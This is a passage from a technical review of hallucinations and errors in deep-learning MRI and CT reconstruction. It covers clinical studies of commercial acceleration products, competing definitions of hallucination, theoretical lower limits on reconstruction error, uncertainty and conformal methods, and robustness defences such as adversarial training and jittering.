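Hakim and colleagues, in the *American Journal of Neuroradiology*, examined Siemens's Deep Resolve Boost in brain imaging. Iagaru and colleagues cite the study's results as evidence that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. The accelerated scans had good or fair image quality in 94.5% of cases, and 95.7% of sequences looked at least as good as the standard acquisition. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, commonly in the brainstem and the deep grey matter, and existing artefacts were more pronounced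 in 27.3%. The hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also harder to delineate.

If the figures for quality and new artefacts refer to the same sequences, at least 80% of those sequences had a new artefact and still looked no worse overall than the standard scan. A study of overall image quality alone would have missed the artefacts.

The 84.8% includes new artefacts of every kind, many of which look nothing like disease, so it is not a rate of false lesions. But Hakim and colleagues show two patients whose accelerated images contained new signal changes in the temporal lobes that could pass for disease. These images had less noise and looked slightly better than the standard ones. Other sequences from the same examinations, including high-resolution three-dimensional images, showed that there were no lesions, so a radiologist who checked them could have avoided the mistake.

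Haller and his co-authors describe a patient whose standard brain scan showed probable micrometastases, which are very small secondary tumours. The lesions seemed to have disappeared in a follow-up scan made with a commercial acceleration product, but a later standard scan showed them again. The authors checked that small differences in slice position did not explain this. Such an error could be especially harmful during cancer treatment, because a doctor might take the disappearance as a sign that the treatment was working.

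In another patient, a commercial method shortened a scan from 3 minutes 38 seconds to 45 seconds, a roughly fivefold acceleration that is slightly beyond the usual commercial range of 2 to 4. Several small white-matter lesions became so faint in the faster scan that a radiologist could overlook them.

The review nevertheless concludes that nobody has reported hallucinations from commercial tools used with recommended protocols. The vanished micrometastases fit that conclusion only if the hospital didn't use the recommended settings, but the review doesn't give the acceleration for that scan.

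Some errors affect measurements without producing any visible false structure. The same review describes a study of patients with multiple sclerosis in which accelerated images lowered the measured volume of the whole brain by 0.9% and raised that of the thalamus by 4%. Healthy adults lose about 1% of their brain volume a year, and patients with Alzheimer's disease lose about 3%. Switching from standard to accelerated scans between two appointments could therefore look like almost a year of normal shrinkage.

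Networks can also invent detail in super-resolution, where they sharpen a low-resolution image. Granstedt and colleagues reduced the resolution of a CT image by a factor of four and had a network restore it. The result contained two extra loops of bowel and some features resembling plaque. None of this looked wrong until they compared it with the original image, which a physics-based algorithm had computed from complete data. They contrast these errors with the streaks from a scan with a limited range of angles, which are obvious and have a known cause.

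An experimental super-resolution tool in Haller's review made similar mistakes on a brain scan. It invented a lesion at the border between grey and white matter, enlarged one fluid-filled space around a blood vessel and removed a smaller one beside it. Standard measures of signal and contrast may still have improved, because researchers usually calculate them over a large region. Neither example involves a commercial product, and neither shows how often such errors occur.

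### Studies that find no loss in diagnosis

A much larger body of work supports ordinary clinical use. Haller and his co-authors asked manufacturers for published studies of their products and received 93, covering more than 12,000 patients. Of the studies, 41 were prospective, meaning the researchers planned the comparison before collecting the scans. Most found good image quality. Manufacturers may have been less willing to share unfavourable results, so the collection probably overrepresents favourable ones.

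One of the most relevant findings concerns VarNet. According to Muckley and colleagues, earlier work had shown that the variational network they used as a baseline was clinically interchangeable with standard knee imaging at acceleration 4. Interchangeability is a stricter test than asking radiologists whether they like the images. Researchers compare two rates:

- how often two radiologists disagree when both read the standard scan;
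- how often they disagree when one reads the standard scan and the other reads the accelerated one.

If the second rate is hardly higher than the first, switching to the accelerated scan changes the diagnosis no more than switching to another radiologist.

Yet in the tests by Darestani and colleagues, this type of network looked slightly more sensitive to attacks than its rivals, although it reconstructed small abnormalities best. Sensitivity to attacks is therefore a poor way to predict which network will make the fewest mistakes in ordinary use.

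Studies of other body parts and products mostly point the same way:

- Bash, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Enables 60% Accelerated Volumetric Brain MRI While Preserving Quantitative Performance*, ran a prospective study at several hospitals with several readers. They tested SubtleMR, a product that processes the finished image, and software that measures brain structures gave similar results with it.
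- In liver scans that included carcinomas and metastases, *Deep learning-enhanced super-resolution diffusion-weighted liver MRI* reports that lesions stood out more clearly, with an average score of 4.13 instead of 3.73.
- In scans of the eye socket, *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences* found sharper edges in most comparisons but no difference in how confidently two readers detected abnormalities.
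- *Deep Learning MRI Halves Time While Preserving Quality*, a trade-press report, describes a retrospective comparison of 113 pairs of brain, spine, head and neck sequences from 26 patients. Four neuroradiologists rated them without knowing which were accelerated.

These results are good evidence that learned reconstruction doesn't routinely spoil scans, but weaker evidence about rare or tiny errors. Suppose two radiologists disagree about 10% of standard knee scans, and a network creates a misleading detail in another 1%. The disagreement rate would rise to about 11%, and the methods would still count as interchangeable in a study that tolerated a difference of five percentage points. But a hospital that performed 10,000 such scans a year would have 100 misleading ones.

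Sample size also limits what a study can show. If a study of n patients finds no false details, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. That is 2% for the 152 patients in a prospective study of small liver lesions that Haller cites, and more than 11% for 26 patients. The 12,000 patients in the whole collection would give a much lower limit if researchers had checked all of them for false details, but only 27 of the 93 studies clearly included a separate analysis of small lesions.

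The choice of outcome also matters. Brain volumes would not reveal a missing metastasis, because a sphere 4 mm across has a volume of about 0.03 ml, less than 0.003% of a typical brain. Nor does finding no significant difference show that two methods are equivalent. In the liver study, the artefact scores were 3.84 for standard images and 3.61 for learned ones (p = 0.08). If higher scores are better, as they are for the study's other ratings, the learned images may have had slightly worse artefacts in a sample too small to confirm it.

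In a small study that looked directly for tiny lesions, Haller and his co-authors report that accelerated images had a sensitivity of 92% in 33 patients with 94 brain metastases. Readers missed five lesions on these images and were more likely to miss those that were smaller than 4 mm and took up less contrast agent. Radiation oncologists' outlines of the tumours did not differ detectably. Missing a metastasis could change a patient's treatment if it is the only one, but may not if there are many. The study used an unusual fast protocol that also reduced the resolution, so a better protocol might have preserved some of the missed lesions.

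### Four causes of false detail

These errors have at least four different causes, and the remedy for one may do nothing for another.

Sometimes the scanner did not record enough information. In the FDA team's CT example, reducing the resolution discarded fine detail, so the network had to fill it in from what it had learned on other images. Undersampled MRI carries the same risk. Haller's review reproduces a series of brain scans in which abnormalities vanished mostly at accelerations above 24. The competition's radiologists were already rejecting images at 8, presumably because a lesion becomes hard to judge long before it disappears.

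According to the review, hallucinations are unlikely to be a problem at accelerations of 2 to 4. That conclusion doesn't necessarily apply to GE's Sonic DL, which is advertised as reaching accelerations of up to 12. But heart and three-dimensional scans contain extra redundancy, between moments in the heartbeat or along the third dimension, so the same acceleration may be less risky for them than for a single flat image.

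Only more measurements can supply missing information. But a lost lesion doesn't prove that the information was missing, as Calivá and colleagues showed with a retrained U-Net.

Networks also fail on anatomy or scanner settings they have not seen before, as happened in the Transfer track. Scanners sample k-space more densely than necessary along one direction. Siemens and Philips scanners keep the extra values in the raw data file, while GE scanners remove them automatically. This minor difference in storage lowered the SSIM of some networks by 0.1 to 0.4 unless their designers adjusted for it. GE's version of one standard brain sequence also had a different type of contrast. Suitable training data or better preparation of the input could fix much of this, because neither the patient's anatomy nor the physics of the scan had become harder to reconstruct. The problem is harder to fix for rare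 diseases, because even a large training set may contain no examples of them.

Sensitivity to noise is the cause most closely related to the attack experiments. A repeat scan can help identify it because the patient's anatomy stays the same while the noise changes. If a false vessel appears in one scan and not in the next, noise is a plausible cause, though movement between the scans could have the same effect. If it appears every time, the network is probably reacting to something constant, such as an implant or a gap in the sampling pattern. Researchers can run a similar test without a second scan by repeatedly adding fresh simulated noise to one set of measurements and counting how often the detail appears. No such test was reported for the false structures in the 2020 contest, so they don't show how many ordinary errors noise causes.

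Finally, some false details are conventional artefacts that would appear even without a neural network. Haller and his co-authors describe an accelerated scan of the lower spine in which an uneven signal inside the spinal canal looked like a possible tumour. A standard scan several days later was normal. They suggest that the scanner's settings caused the uneven signal, either because the hospital had shortened the sequence so much that the signal from the fluid around the nerves had no time to recover, or because the new settings had changed how flowing fluid appeared.

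The causes can also combine. Metal near the brain distorts any MRI scan, and a radiologist usually recognises the distortion. Neurospin's false vessel may have begun as such a distortion, which the network then turned into what looked like anatomy. Muckley and colleagues saw at least one similar case, in which an early part of the network seemed to create an artefact that later parts reshaped into a normal-looking structure.

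Researchers can separate the network's effects from the scanner's by reconstructing the same raw data with a conventional method as well. *Deep Learning-Based Image Quality Enhancement Combining Denoising and Super-Resolution* did this for breast MRI with Deep Resolve Boost and a related sharpening product. The learned images had less noise, and lesions seemed to stand out more, although the measured contrast had hardly changed. Both sets of images came from the same scans, so the differences must have come from the software. Hakim and colleagues compared accelerated scans with separate standard ones, so the new artefacts they found could have come from the faster acquisition, the network or both.

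Hospitals often can't make this comparison themselves. Haller and his co-authors point out that when a manufacturer builds the network into the scanner, users may have no access to the data that go into it. The accelerated sequence also usually replaces the slower one, so the radiologist has no standard image to check against.

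## Limits on any reconstruction method and ways to check for false detail

Without a standard scan for comparison, a radiologist has to judge from a single reconstruction whether a detail is real. Software can check the image against the measurements, but if two realistic images fit the measurements equally well, no calculation can determine which one is correct. Researchers also disagree about which errors such a check should look for.

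### Three definitions of hallucination

Granstedt and colleagues define a hallucination as an error plausible enough to pass for a correct result. Plausibility depends on the observer and the task, so a detail that fools a patient or a diagnostic program may not fool a radiologist. Errors below a chosen threshold of plausibility are ordinary artefacts, which are obvious and have a known cause. A hallucination is impactful if it harms the device's performance and benign otherwise, though a benign one can become impactful if a doctor later uses the image for another purpose. The definition captures the risk that a learned method could make fewer serious errors than a conventional one and still harm more patients because nobody notices them. But Granstedt and colleagues leave the threshold to future studies, so two laboratories could count the same errors differently.

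Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, define hallucinations by their origin instead. They split the true image x and the reconstruction x̂ into a measured part and a null-space part. If N is the projection that keeps only the null-space part, their hallucination map is

Nx̂ − Nx, at every pixel where Nx̂ is not zero

The map shows errors that come from the method's assumptions about images and leaves out errors in the measured part, which may come from noise or an inaccurate model of the scanner. Researchers can also use a wider null space that includes patterns the scanner records too weakly to recover reliably. This matters for scanners with several coils, where the strict null space may be empty.

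Iagaru and colleagues define hallucination as the transfer of a false detail. Let x be the true image and d a detail that the patient does not have. A method hallucinates d with size η, for a chosen set of possible noise vectors, if:

- x + d is a realistic image;
- for every noise vector in the set, the reconstruction lies within η of x + d and at least η away from x;
- for at least one of them, the reconstruction is exactly x + d.

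The detail d can also be the negative of a real lesion, so the definition covers erased details. In their experiments, the researchers measured distance only within a small region.

The three definitions often disagree:

| Error | Plausible error | Null-space error | Detail transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious aliasing in a zero-filled MRI scan | No | No | No |
| Convincing false vessel made of skipped frequencies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
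| Fine detail that total variation smooths away | Not if the radiologist recognises the smoothing | Yes | Only if the smoothed image looks like a real scan |
| Convincing false structure due to a fault in the scanner model | Yes | No | Yes, if the noise limit covers the fault |

*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) uses yet another definition of hallucination, which includes plausible false details and visible artefacts that the reconstruction procedure creates, but excludes blurring. A hallucination rate therefore means little unless the researchers state their definition.

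### The feasible set and its diameter

The feasible set F(y) contains every realistic image that could have produced the measurements y. If the norm of the noise is always below ε, then

F(y) = {realistic images x with ‖Ax − y‖ < ε}

The diameter D(y) of the set of images consistent with a measurement y is the largest distance between two images in that set. The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter over all possible measurements.

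Suppose that u and v are two images in F(y) at a distance of D(y). The patient could look like either one, but the method receives the same y in both cases and returns the same image f(y). By the triangle inequality,

D(y) = ‖u − v‖ ≤ ‖u − f(y)‖ + ‖f(y) − v‖

so at least one of the two errors is D(y)/2 or more. Half the worst-case kernel size is therefore a lower limit on the worst-case error of every method, whether it uses a neural network or total variation.

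In *On the existence of optimal set-valued decoders and their accuracy bounds*, Gottschling, Campodonico and colleagues (2023) proved this for general measures of distance and for methods that return several images, extending older work on optimal recovery. They also proved that the best method's worst-case error is never larger than the full kernel size. That method returns the centre of the feasible set, the image whose greatest distance from any member is as small as possible. With three images that are all 1 apart, the centre is about 0.58 from each, so even the best method can't always reach the lower limit of 0.5. The centre may also be an image that no patient could produce. For example, the midpoint between a scan with a lesion and the same scan without it shows the lesion at half strength.

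The designed tumour from the earlier example has a norm of 0.4, but its measurements have a norm of only 0.0056. If the noise can exceed 0.0028, some measurements fit both the healthy patient and the patient with the tumour, so every method makes an error of at least 0.2 on one of them. Allowing more amplification could reduce errors if there were no noise, but it can't reduce this minimum error. Only better measurements or more knowledge about which images are realistic can do that.

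Iagaru and colleagues illustrated this with handwritten digits, which they blurred and shrank from 28 × 28 pixels to 12 × 12. They trained three networks to restore the digits, each at a different noise level, and left every 1, 3 and 4 out of the training data. Without noise, no two digits in the collection had exactly the same small image, so the kernel size was zero. The network trained without noise produced no hallucinations in the first 100 test images, and it restored even the digits left out of its training data. The other two networks were trained with noise of norm 0.3 and 0.6, while the closest small images were only 0.2 to 0.4 apart. Both produced false digits, and the one trained with more noise produced more of them, turning a 4 into a 9, for example.

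A worst-case limit may depend on a single strange pair of images, so *Average Kernel Sizes* (Gottschling, Iagaru and colleagues, 2025) derives a limit on the average error instead. This limit is half the average distance between images that share the same measurements. Engineers can calculate it before training a model if they can generate such images. The paper tests the limit on microscopy and satellite data, not MRI.

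A method can have a low average error and still miss rare lesions. Suppose that 10% of patients with the same measurements have a detail of size 1. Two patients drawn at random differ 18% of the time, so the average distance between them is 0.18 and the lower limit on the average error is half that, 0.09. A method that always leaves the detail out has an average error of 0.1, close to the limit, but it is wrong for every patient who has the detail.

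### Why a stable method can still be wrong

If a scanner measures only the first of two pixels, so that A = [1, 0], and the second pixel can be 0 or 1, then a noiseless measurement y is consistent with both (y, 0) and (y, 1), and the feasible set has diameter 1. The method f(y) = (y, 0) always sets the second pixel to 0. Changing the measurement by 0.01 changes the image by 0.01, so the method would pass attack tests that look for amplified perturbations, but it erases the detail whenever the second pixel is 1.

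This example also shows a gap in the null-space definition. The null-space part of (y, 0) is zero, so the hallucination map of Bhadra and colleagues is blank even for a patient whose second pixel is 1. They designed the map this way because a method that adds nothing to the null space imposes no assumption about it. But a radiologist who reads the zero in the second pixel as healthy tissue would be wrong about this patient. Under the definition of Iagaru and colleagues, the method transfers the false detail (0, −1).

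They proved a general version. Suppose a method returns only realistic images. Given the measurements y, it returns z, and no possible noise moves its output more than η from z. If η is less than half of D(y), the method hallucinates a detail of size η for some patient. F(y) contains two images a distance D(y) apart, so z must be at least D(y)/2 from one of them. For a patient with that image, which is also realistic, the method's output is wrong. Because the method is stable, a second scan with different noise would produce nearly the same wrong image, so repeating the scan would not reveal the error.

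The same conclusion holds for a data-consistent method whose reconstructions from one set of measurements lie within η of one another. A network that returns a single image always meets this condition. If the network's images are realistic and fit the data, it transfers some false detail whenever the feasible set contains more than one image.

A method can also be vulnerable to attack without hallucinating in normal use, so neither robustness to attack nor freedom from hallucination guarantees the other. The earlier scanner with A = [1, 0.01] records 1 for the image (1, 0) and 1.01 for (1, 1). A method that returns whichever of these two images fits the measurement better is always right if the noise stays below 0.005. But near 1.005, a tiny change in the measurement flips the second pixel, so an attacker who can shift the measurement by slightly more than 0.005 can choose the answer.

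This seems to contradict Granstedt and colleagues, who write that devices whose output changes greatly after a small change in the input are more likely to hallucinate. That may well be true of the networks now in use, but making a network more stable won't always make its images more accurate, because past a certain point the network becomes stable by ignoring weak evidence of a lesion. Granstedt and colleagues also acknowledge that an attack doesn't measure plausibility, so it can show that a network is unstable without showing that the resulting error would fool anyone.

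### Estimating the diameter from a data set

Nobody can list every realistic brain scan, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter from a collection of N images:

1. Compute the measurements Axₙ for every image xₙ in the collection.
2. For a given y, select every image whose measurements lie within the noise limit ε of y.
3. Compute the distance between each pair of selected images.
4. Take the largest distance as the estimate of D(y).

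If the search finds two different images, a radiologist can compare them to see which details the measurements do not determine. For that y, the worst-case error of any method is at least half the distance between the two images.

The estimate can't exceed the true diameter, which is the largest distance between any two images in the feasible set, because the selected images are only part of that set. It is usually too small. If the collection contains no scan with a particular tumour, the estimate leaves that tumour out even if it would fit the measurements. Iagaru and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true diameter as N grows, provided that the sampling can reach every kind of realistic image. With a finite collection, a large estimate is cause for concern, but a small one doesn't rule out a large true diameter.

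The search covered more than 16,500 fastMRI brain slices of 320 × 320 pixels, with a simulated single coil at acceleration 8 and 22 fully sampled lines at the centre of k-space. No one has established the right noise limit for this problem, so the test was whether the difference between the slices with the closest measurements could be noise. A U-Net still reconstructed details from each slice that were absent from the other, so the difference could not be noise. The automatic search therefore found no usable pairs.

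It worked much better on satellite images. Each pixel of the low-resolution image depends only on nearby pixels of the original, so the researchers could cut 179 pairs of images into more than 100,000 small patches and find matches among them. This isn't possible with MRI scans, because every k-space value depends on the whole image.

For MRI, the researchers made their own pairs of scans with almost the same measurements. They took a detail from one scan, kept only its null-space part, pasted it into another scan and blended the edges. They added blood vessels to one brain, removed some from another, replaced a ventricle (one of the brain's fluid-filled spaces) and inserted a pineal cyst. All four edited images looked realistic to them, but the U-Net's reconstructions showed none of the changes. The U-Net could therefore miss such a cyst in a real patient.

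A fifth attempt, with a larger mass, was less successful. Part of the mass showed up in the measurements, so its null-space part looked quite different from the original. This is expected for a large structure, since the scanner had fully sampled the centre of k-space.

To test the lower limit on many scans, the researchers generated 2,000 pairs by swapping ventricles, which lie in nearly the same place in most brains. They discarded pairs whose measurements differed too much (a signal-to-noise ratio below 30), pairs with a reconstruction that didn't fit its measurements, and pairs whose two reconstructions differed too much, leaving 1,686. If the ratio is in decibels, 30 means a difference of about 3%, slightly above the largest perturbation in Morshuis and colleagues' attacks on knee scans.

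For each pair, they compared the U-Net's larger error with half the distance between the two images. The error was usually above this lower limit but of the same order of magnitude. To reach the limit, the network would have had to return the average of the two ventricles, and it usually returned something that matched neither. Some errors were larger than the full distance, which confirms that the estimated diameter is not an upper limit on the error.

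The experiment shows that the limit is large enough to matter for a real network. It doesn't show how often patients have such look-alikes, because the researchers built every pair to be hard to distinguish and then removed those that the U-Net distinguished too well.

In a smaller test, the researchers took a case where the U-Net had missed a pasted detail and added ten different samples of random noise to the measurements. Within the region of the detail, the reconstruction changed by at most about 1% of the size of the error, so the network made practically the same mistake all ten times. Because the noise was random, the test does not show how the network would respond to an attack.

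### Testing one suspicious detail

The pasting method can also help a radiologist who doubts a detail. The software first confirms that the reconstruction fits the measurements. The radiologist then chooses a replacement, such as healthy tissue in place of a cyst, and the software adds the null-space part of the difference between the replacement and the original detail. If the result looks like a real scan without the cyst, the measurements can't show whether the cyst exists. If the cyst is still visible, or the result looks unnatural, the measurements support the cyst's presence.

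This test requires no true image, and it answers the question that matters to the patient. But it works only for linear forward models, and only for details that somebody thinks to question. A radiologist is unlikely to test a patch of normal-looking brain for a missing tumour. A poor choice of replacement could also make a doubtful detail look reliable.

Multi-coil data are also a problem because their strict null space may be empty. The projection would then remove every replacement, and the software would seem to confirm every detail, even though noise would still hide many changes to the image. The wider null space of Bhadra and colleagues might solve this, but Iagaru and colleagues tested only single-coil MRI.

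### Error maps that need the true image

Bhadra and colleagues designed their null-space maps for testing methods, because the maps require the null-space part of the true image, which only a laboratory with full data can compute. They also define a map for the measured part, which doesn't require the true image. But this map is almost blank for a method that enforces data consistency, even if the method adds many false details in the null space.

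They tested the null-space map on simulated single-coil MRI at acceleration 3. They trained a U-Net on 2,500 adult brain images from fastMRI and compared it with total variation and with deep image prior, an untrained network that fits each scan separately. The test used 69 adult scans similar to the training data and 69 scans from a study of children who had undergone epilepsy surgery. They smoothed each map, kept the brightest 5% of values and measured SSIM in the regions that remained. The median values were:

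| Test scans | U-Net | Total variation | Deep image prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, similar to the training data | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Children after surgery | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Training clearly helped on familiar scans, but most of the advantage disappeared on unfamiliar ones, where the U-Net also added false structures that the other two methods did not. The scans of children also came from different scanners, so anatomy alone may not explain the drop.

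The hallucination maps separated two kinds of error that an ordinary error map combines. The researchers had added random phase errors to the measurements, which produced a false structure in the images from all three methods. This structure was prominent in the error map but absent from the hallucination map because it came from errors in the data, though it would be just as misleading for a patient.

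The processing discards any region smaller than 100 pixels, so it would remove the 4 × 4 lesion from the earlier example. Bhadra and colleagues present this processing only as a simple illustration, and a laboratory could choose other settings.

Granstedt and colleagues discuss another laboratory measure, the hallucination index, which compares the statistical distribution of the reconstructions with that of the true images. It also requires the true images, and they point out that it is hard to set a threshold between faithful and hallucinated reconstructions. *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), also from the FDA, warns that readers without a reference image may easily mistake a hallucination for real anatomy.

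### The spread of repeated reconstructions

A diffusion model's images vary from run to run, so researchers can treat disagreement between them as a sign that a detail is uncertain. They usually show this disagreement as an uncertainty map, which gives each pixel's variance or standard deviation across the runs.

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models for Magnetic Resonance Fingerprinting* (2024) ran a model ten times on each scan from a type of MRI that measures physical properties of tissue. Errors were larger where the runs disagreed more. Both error and disagreement were larger in the fluid around the brain, the fat and the skull than in the brain tissue. A good match between disagreement and error over the whole image can therefore come largely from areas where few radiologists would look for a tumour.

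Classical methods can also produce uncertainty maps. *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (2026) treats total variation and wavelet sparsity as probability distributions over images and draws samples from them. With both, uncertainty and error rose as undersampling increased, but the total variation map matched the errors better.

The map thus depends on the assumptions as well as the data. *Product-of-Gaussian-Mixture Diffusion Models for Joint Nonlinear MRI Reconstruction* (2026) computed variance maps from 100 reconstructions with each of three related models. One model gave slightly higher variance inside the thigh and shin bones, and another gave the highest variance at every acceleration. Because the models used the same data, their estimates of the image's uncertainty can't all be correct.

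Repeated runs reveal only the alternatives that are likely under the model. If a model always sets the second pixel of the two-pixel image to 0, the spread across runs is zero, but the error may be 1. Even when the model's probabilities are correct, if 1% of patients with these measurements have a lesion, ten runs will show no lesion about 90% of the time. A model that has never trained on that type of lesion may give it a probability close to zero. Iagaru and colleagues similarly object that nobody can yet guarantee that a diffusion model returns only realistic images, so its confidence may be misplaced.

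A variance map also doesn't show in what way the images differ. If a bright spot of height 1 appears in 10% of runs, the standard deviation at that pixel is 0.3, and ordinary noise can produce the same value. Showing the radiologist several of the images would preserve the difference between an occasional spot and noise.

### Conformal bounds

Conformal prediction adds a guarantee that a variance map lacks, using scans whose true images are known. *CUTE-MRI* (2025) applies it to quantities derived from an accelerated scan. For each calibration scan, the software divides the actual error by the predicted uncertainty. With 99 calibration scans and a target of 90%, it takes the 90th smallest of these ratios and multiplies each new patient's predicted uncertainty by it. The resulting interval contains the true value for at least 90% of new patients, if they resemble the calibration patients.

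That guarantee is an average over patients. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have a rare lesion and the interval is wrong for all 50. If it is right for 900 of the other 950, the method still meets the 90% guarantee. The guarantee also no longer applies if a new scanner, an unfamiliar disease or an attack makes the new scans unlike the calibration scans.

The choice of which quantity to bound matters just as much. *Conformal Bounds on Full-Reference Image Quality for Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) bounds the quality of the whole image. The scanner collects data until the bound meets a chosen threshold, which in one example happens at acceleration 8. This is a sensible way to save time on easy scans, but even a correct bound on a whole-image score gives little protection against losing a small lesion.

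### Learned uncertainty maps and detectors

Other methods train a network to predict an interval for every pixel. *QUTCC* (2025) does this for several imaging problems and then corrects the intervals with conformal calibration. In one MRI example, QUTCC and an older method, Im2Im, both added a feature that was absent from the true image. Both also gave high uncertainty there, so a radiologist with the uncertainty map would have had reason to doubt the feature. A single example isn't enough to establish how often this happens.

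*Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reports that regions of high predicted uncertainty coincided with real lesions. The researchers also used the highest uncertainty at acceleration 4 as a threshold for judging scans at higher accelerations. They warn that the predictions become unreliable when the reconstruction network is "confidently wrong", because the uncertainty network works from the reconstructed image.

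Rare details are a problem even for a perfectly trained network. Suppose the second pixel is 1 in 2% of patients with the same measurements and 0 in the rest. The 5th and 95th percentiles are then both 0, so the correct 90% interval runs from 0 to 0. It contains the true value for 98% of patients, which exceeds the 90% target, but it shows no uncertainty for the 2% whose lesion it misses.

A detector that labels each detail true or false faces the same limit. If two patients produce the same measurements, a single-image network gives them the same reconstruction, so the detector receives identical inputs and must give the same answer for both. It can report that a detail is uncertain but not which patient has it. A classical reconstruction can't identify the patient either, because it uses the same measurements. In tests by Buğday and colleagues, comparison with a total variation reconstruction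 failed to reveal even false details created by an attack.

Detectors are more likely to catch an error when the data contain evidence that the network failed to use, as happened with the standard U-Net and the small features that Calivá and colleagues added to knee scans. *CHEM* (2025) tries to locate the regions where a network is most likely to hallucinate, but it covers image processing in general, not medical scans. A detector for hospitals would need training examples of false and missing details from the reconstruction network it checks, and new examples whenever the manufacturer updated that network.

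## Training and design methods that make reconstruction more robust

Engineers can change how they train a reconstruction network or how it computes the image so that a small perturbation does less damage, instead of adding a detector to flag problems in the output. Several such changes work in experiments, but the measured gain depends heavily on the attack used.

### Attackers who know the defence

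A defence can look strong because it blocks the search for a perturbation, even though the network is no more stable. Suppose a hospital rounds every measurement to the nearest multiple of some small step before reconstruction. Rounding is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero there and a gradient attack never leaves its starting point. An attacker who knows about the rounding can leave it out when computing the gradient and find a perturbation, somewhat larger than the step, that still corrupts the reconstruction.

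A fair test therefore uses an adaptive attack, in which researchers use everything they know about the defence to compute new perturbations against the complete defended system. Reusing perturbations made for the undefended network is only a transferred attack. *Learning Provably Robust Estimators for Inverse Problems via Jittering* (Krainovic, Soltanolkotabi and Heckel, 2023) cites a case from image classification in which one group reported that a defence based partly on training with noise made classifiers noticeably more robust. Carlini and Wagner retested it and found only small gains compared with adversarial training.

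### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, which the CT phantom study used to protect a diagnostic network, can also protect a reconstruction network. Raj and colleagues look for the network weights that minimise the average, over training images x, of

‖f(Ax) − x‖² + λ · max ‖f(Ax + δ) − x‖², with the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The first term rewards accuracy on clean measurements, and the second rewards accuracy under the worst perturbation within the budget. A larger λ gives the second term more weight. Training starts without the second term, because attacks on a nearly random network are themselves random and prevent it from learning.

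Finding the maximum takes a lot of computation because every training step needs a separate attack on every image. One perturbation shared by all images would take less, but the worst perturbation for one image is rarely the worst for another. Raj and colleagues instead train a second network, G, that takes in the measurements and outputs a perturbation. They train G to increase the reconstruction error and f to reduce it, and they penalize perturbations that exceed the budget.

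For a linear method with a shared perturbation, they could calculate the training's effect. The earlier scanner has A = diag(1, 0.1), and its exact inverse multiplies the second measurement by 10. If the two pixels are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, and λ = 1, the training replaces that factor with 0.1/(0.01 + ε²/2).

| Budget ε | Factor for the second measurement | Strength of the second pixel in the image |
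|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 67% |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 33% |

The first pixel keeps its full strength throughout. The method becomes more stable by fading the detail that the scanner measures weakly.

Raj and colleagues tested deep networks on handwritten digits and photographs of faces, not on medical scans. They attacked each finished network with a new gradient search, so the attack was adapted to the defence and didn't rely on G. Adversarial training gave a lower worst-case error than ordinary training and two other methods at every perturbation size. When A measured all patterns about equally well, adversarial training also improved accuracy without an attack. When A measured some patterns several times more weakly than others, all the networks were about equally accurate on clean data, and the advantage of adversarial training grew with the size of the perturbation.

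The loss of accuracy from adversarial training was greater on real MRI data. *Robust MRI Reconstruction by Smoothed Unrolling (SMUG)* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared adversarial training with SMUG, the defence it proposes, on fastMRI brain scans. The two methods were similarly robust to attack, but adversarial training lost significantly more accuracy on clean scans. It was also less effective against random noise and changes in the sampling rate, which it had not been trained on.

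Adversarial training also takes much longer than ordinary training. In a test on removing noise from photographs, Krainovic and colleagues measured 9.7 hours of computing time for adversarial training and 3.0 hours for ordinary training. They used only three gradient steps per attack, and the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Liang and colleagues used 30. The extra time falls on the manufacturer, because the finished network reconstructs a scan as quickly as one trained the ordinary way.

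### Adding noise during training

Jittering, the noisy training that Genzel and colleagues used, replaces the attack with random noise w. The network learns to minimise the average of

‖f(y + w) − x‖²

Training took the same 3.0 hours as ordinary training in the photograph test, because generating random numbers costs almost nothing.

Krainovic and colleagues proved that jittering can match adversarial training when the task is only to remove noise (A is the identity) and the signal lies in a known subspace. The best linear method under attack projects the data onto the subspace and multiplies the result by a factor α below 1. Jittering produces the same method if engineers choose the right noise level for the attack's maximum size. Random noise is a good substitute for an attack here because A measures every direction within the subspace equally well, leaving no weak direction to exploit.

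The proof also gives the cost in accuracy. If the signal has an average energy of 1 and the ordinary noise inside the subspace has energy s, the average squared error on clean data is

s/(1 + s − ε²)

With s = 0.16, a method designed without an attack in mind uses α = 0.86 and has an error of 0.138 on clean data. Designing for an attack of size ε² = 0.3 lowers α to 0.66 and raises the error on clean data by 35%, to 0.186. Under an attack of that size, the worst-case error falls by only 12%, from 0.712 to 0.627. The lower α also means that everything in the image, including any lesion, appears at 66% of its true strength instead of 86%.

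Jittering falls short when the scanner measures some patterns more weakly than others, because it adds the same amount of noise everywhere while an attacker concentrates on the weak patterns. For a linear method, jittering multiplies a measurement of strength a by a/(a² + τ), where τ is the noise variance relative to the variance of the pixels. In the scanner with A = diag(1, 0.1), lowering the second factor from 10 to 1 requires τ = 0.09. This also lowers the first factor from 1 to 0.92, so the first pixel loses 8% of its strength even though its measurement was never amplified. In the calculation by Raj and colleagues, adversarial training would not have weakened that pixel.

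Experiments with U-Nets followed the same pattern. Jittering matched the robustness of adversarial training at removing noise from photographs. It was more robust than ordinary training but less robust than adversarial training at sharpening blurred photographs and at reconstructing single-coil fastMRI knee scans at acceleration 4. Krainovic and colleagues ran a gradient attack on each trained network, so these attacks were adaptive too. They started every search from a zero perturbation, and additional random starts might have found worse cases.

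Results also depend on the noise level. The researchers chose this level for each budget by training networks at many levels and comparing them on separate data. They mention an earlier study in which a deblurring network trained at constant noise levels remained sensitive to attack. That study limited the perturbation in the maximum norm, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

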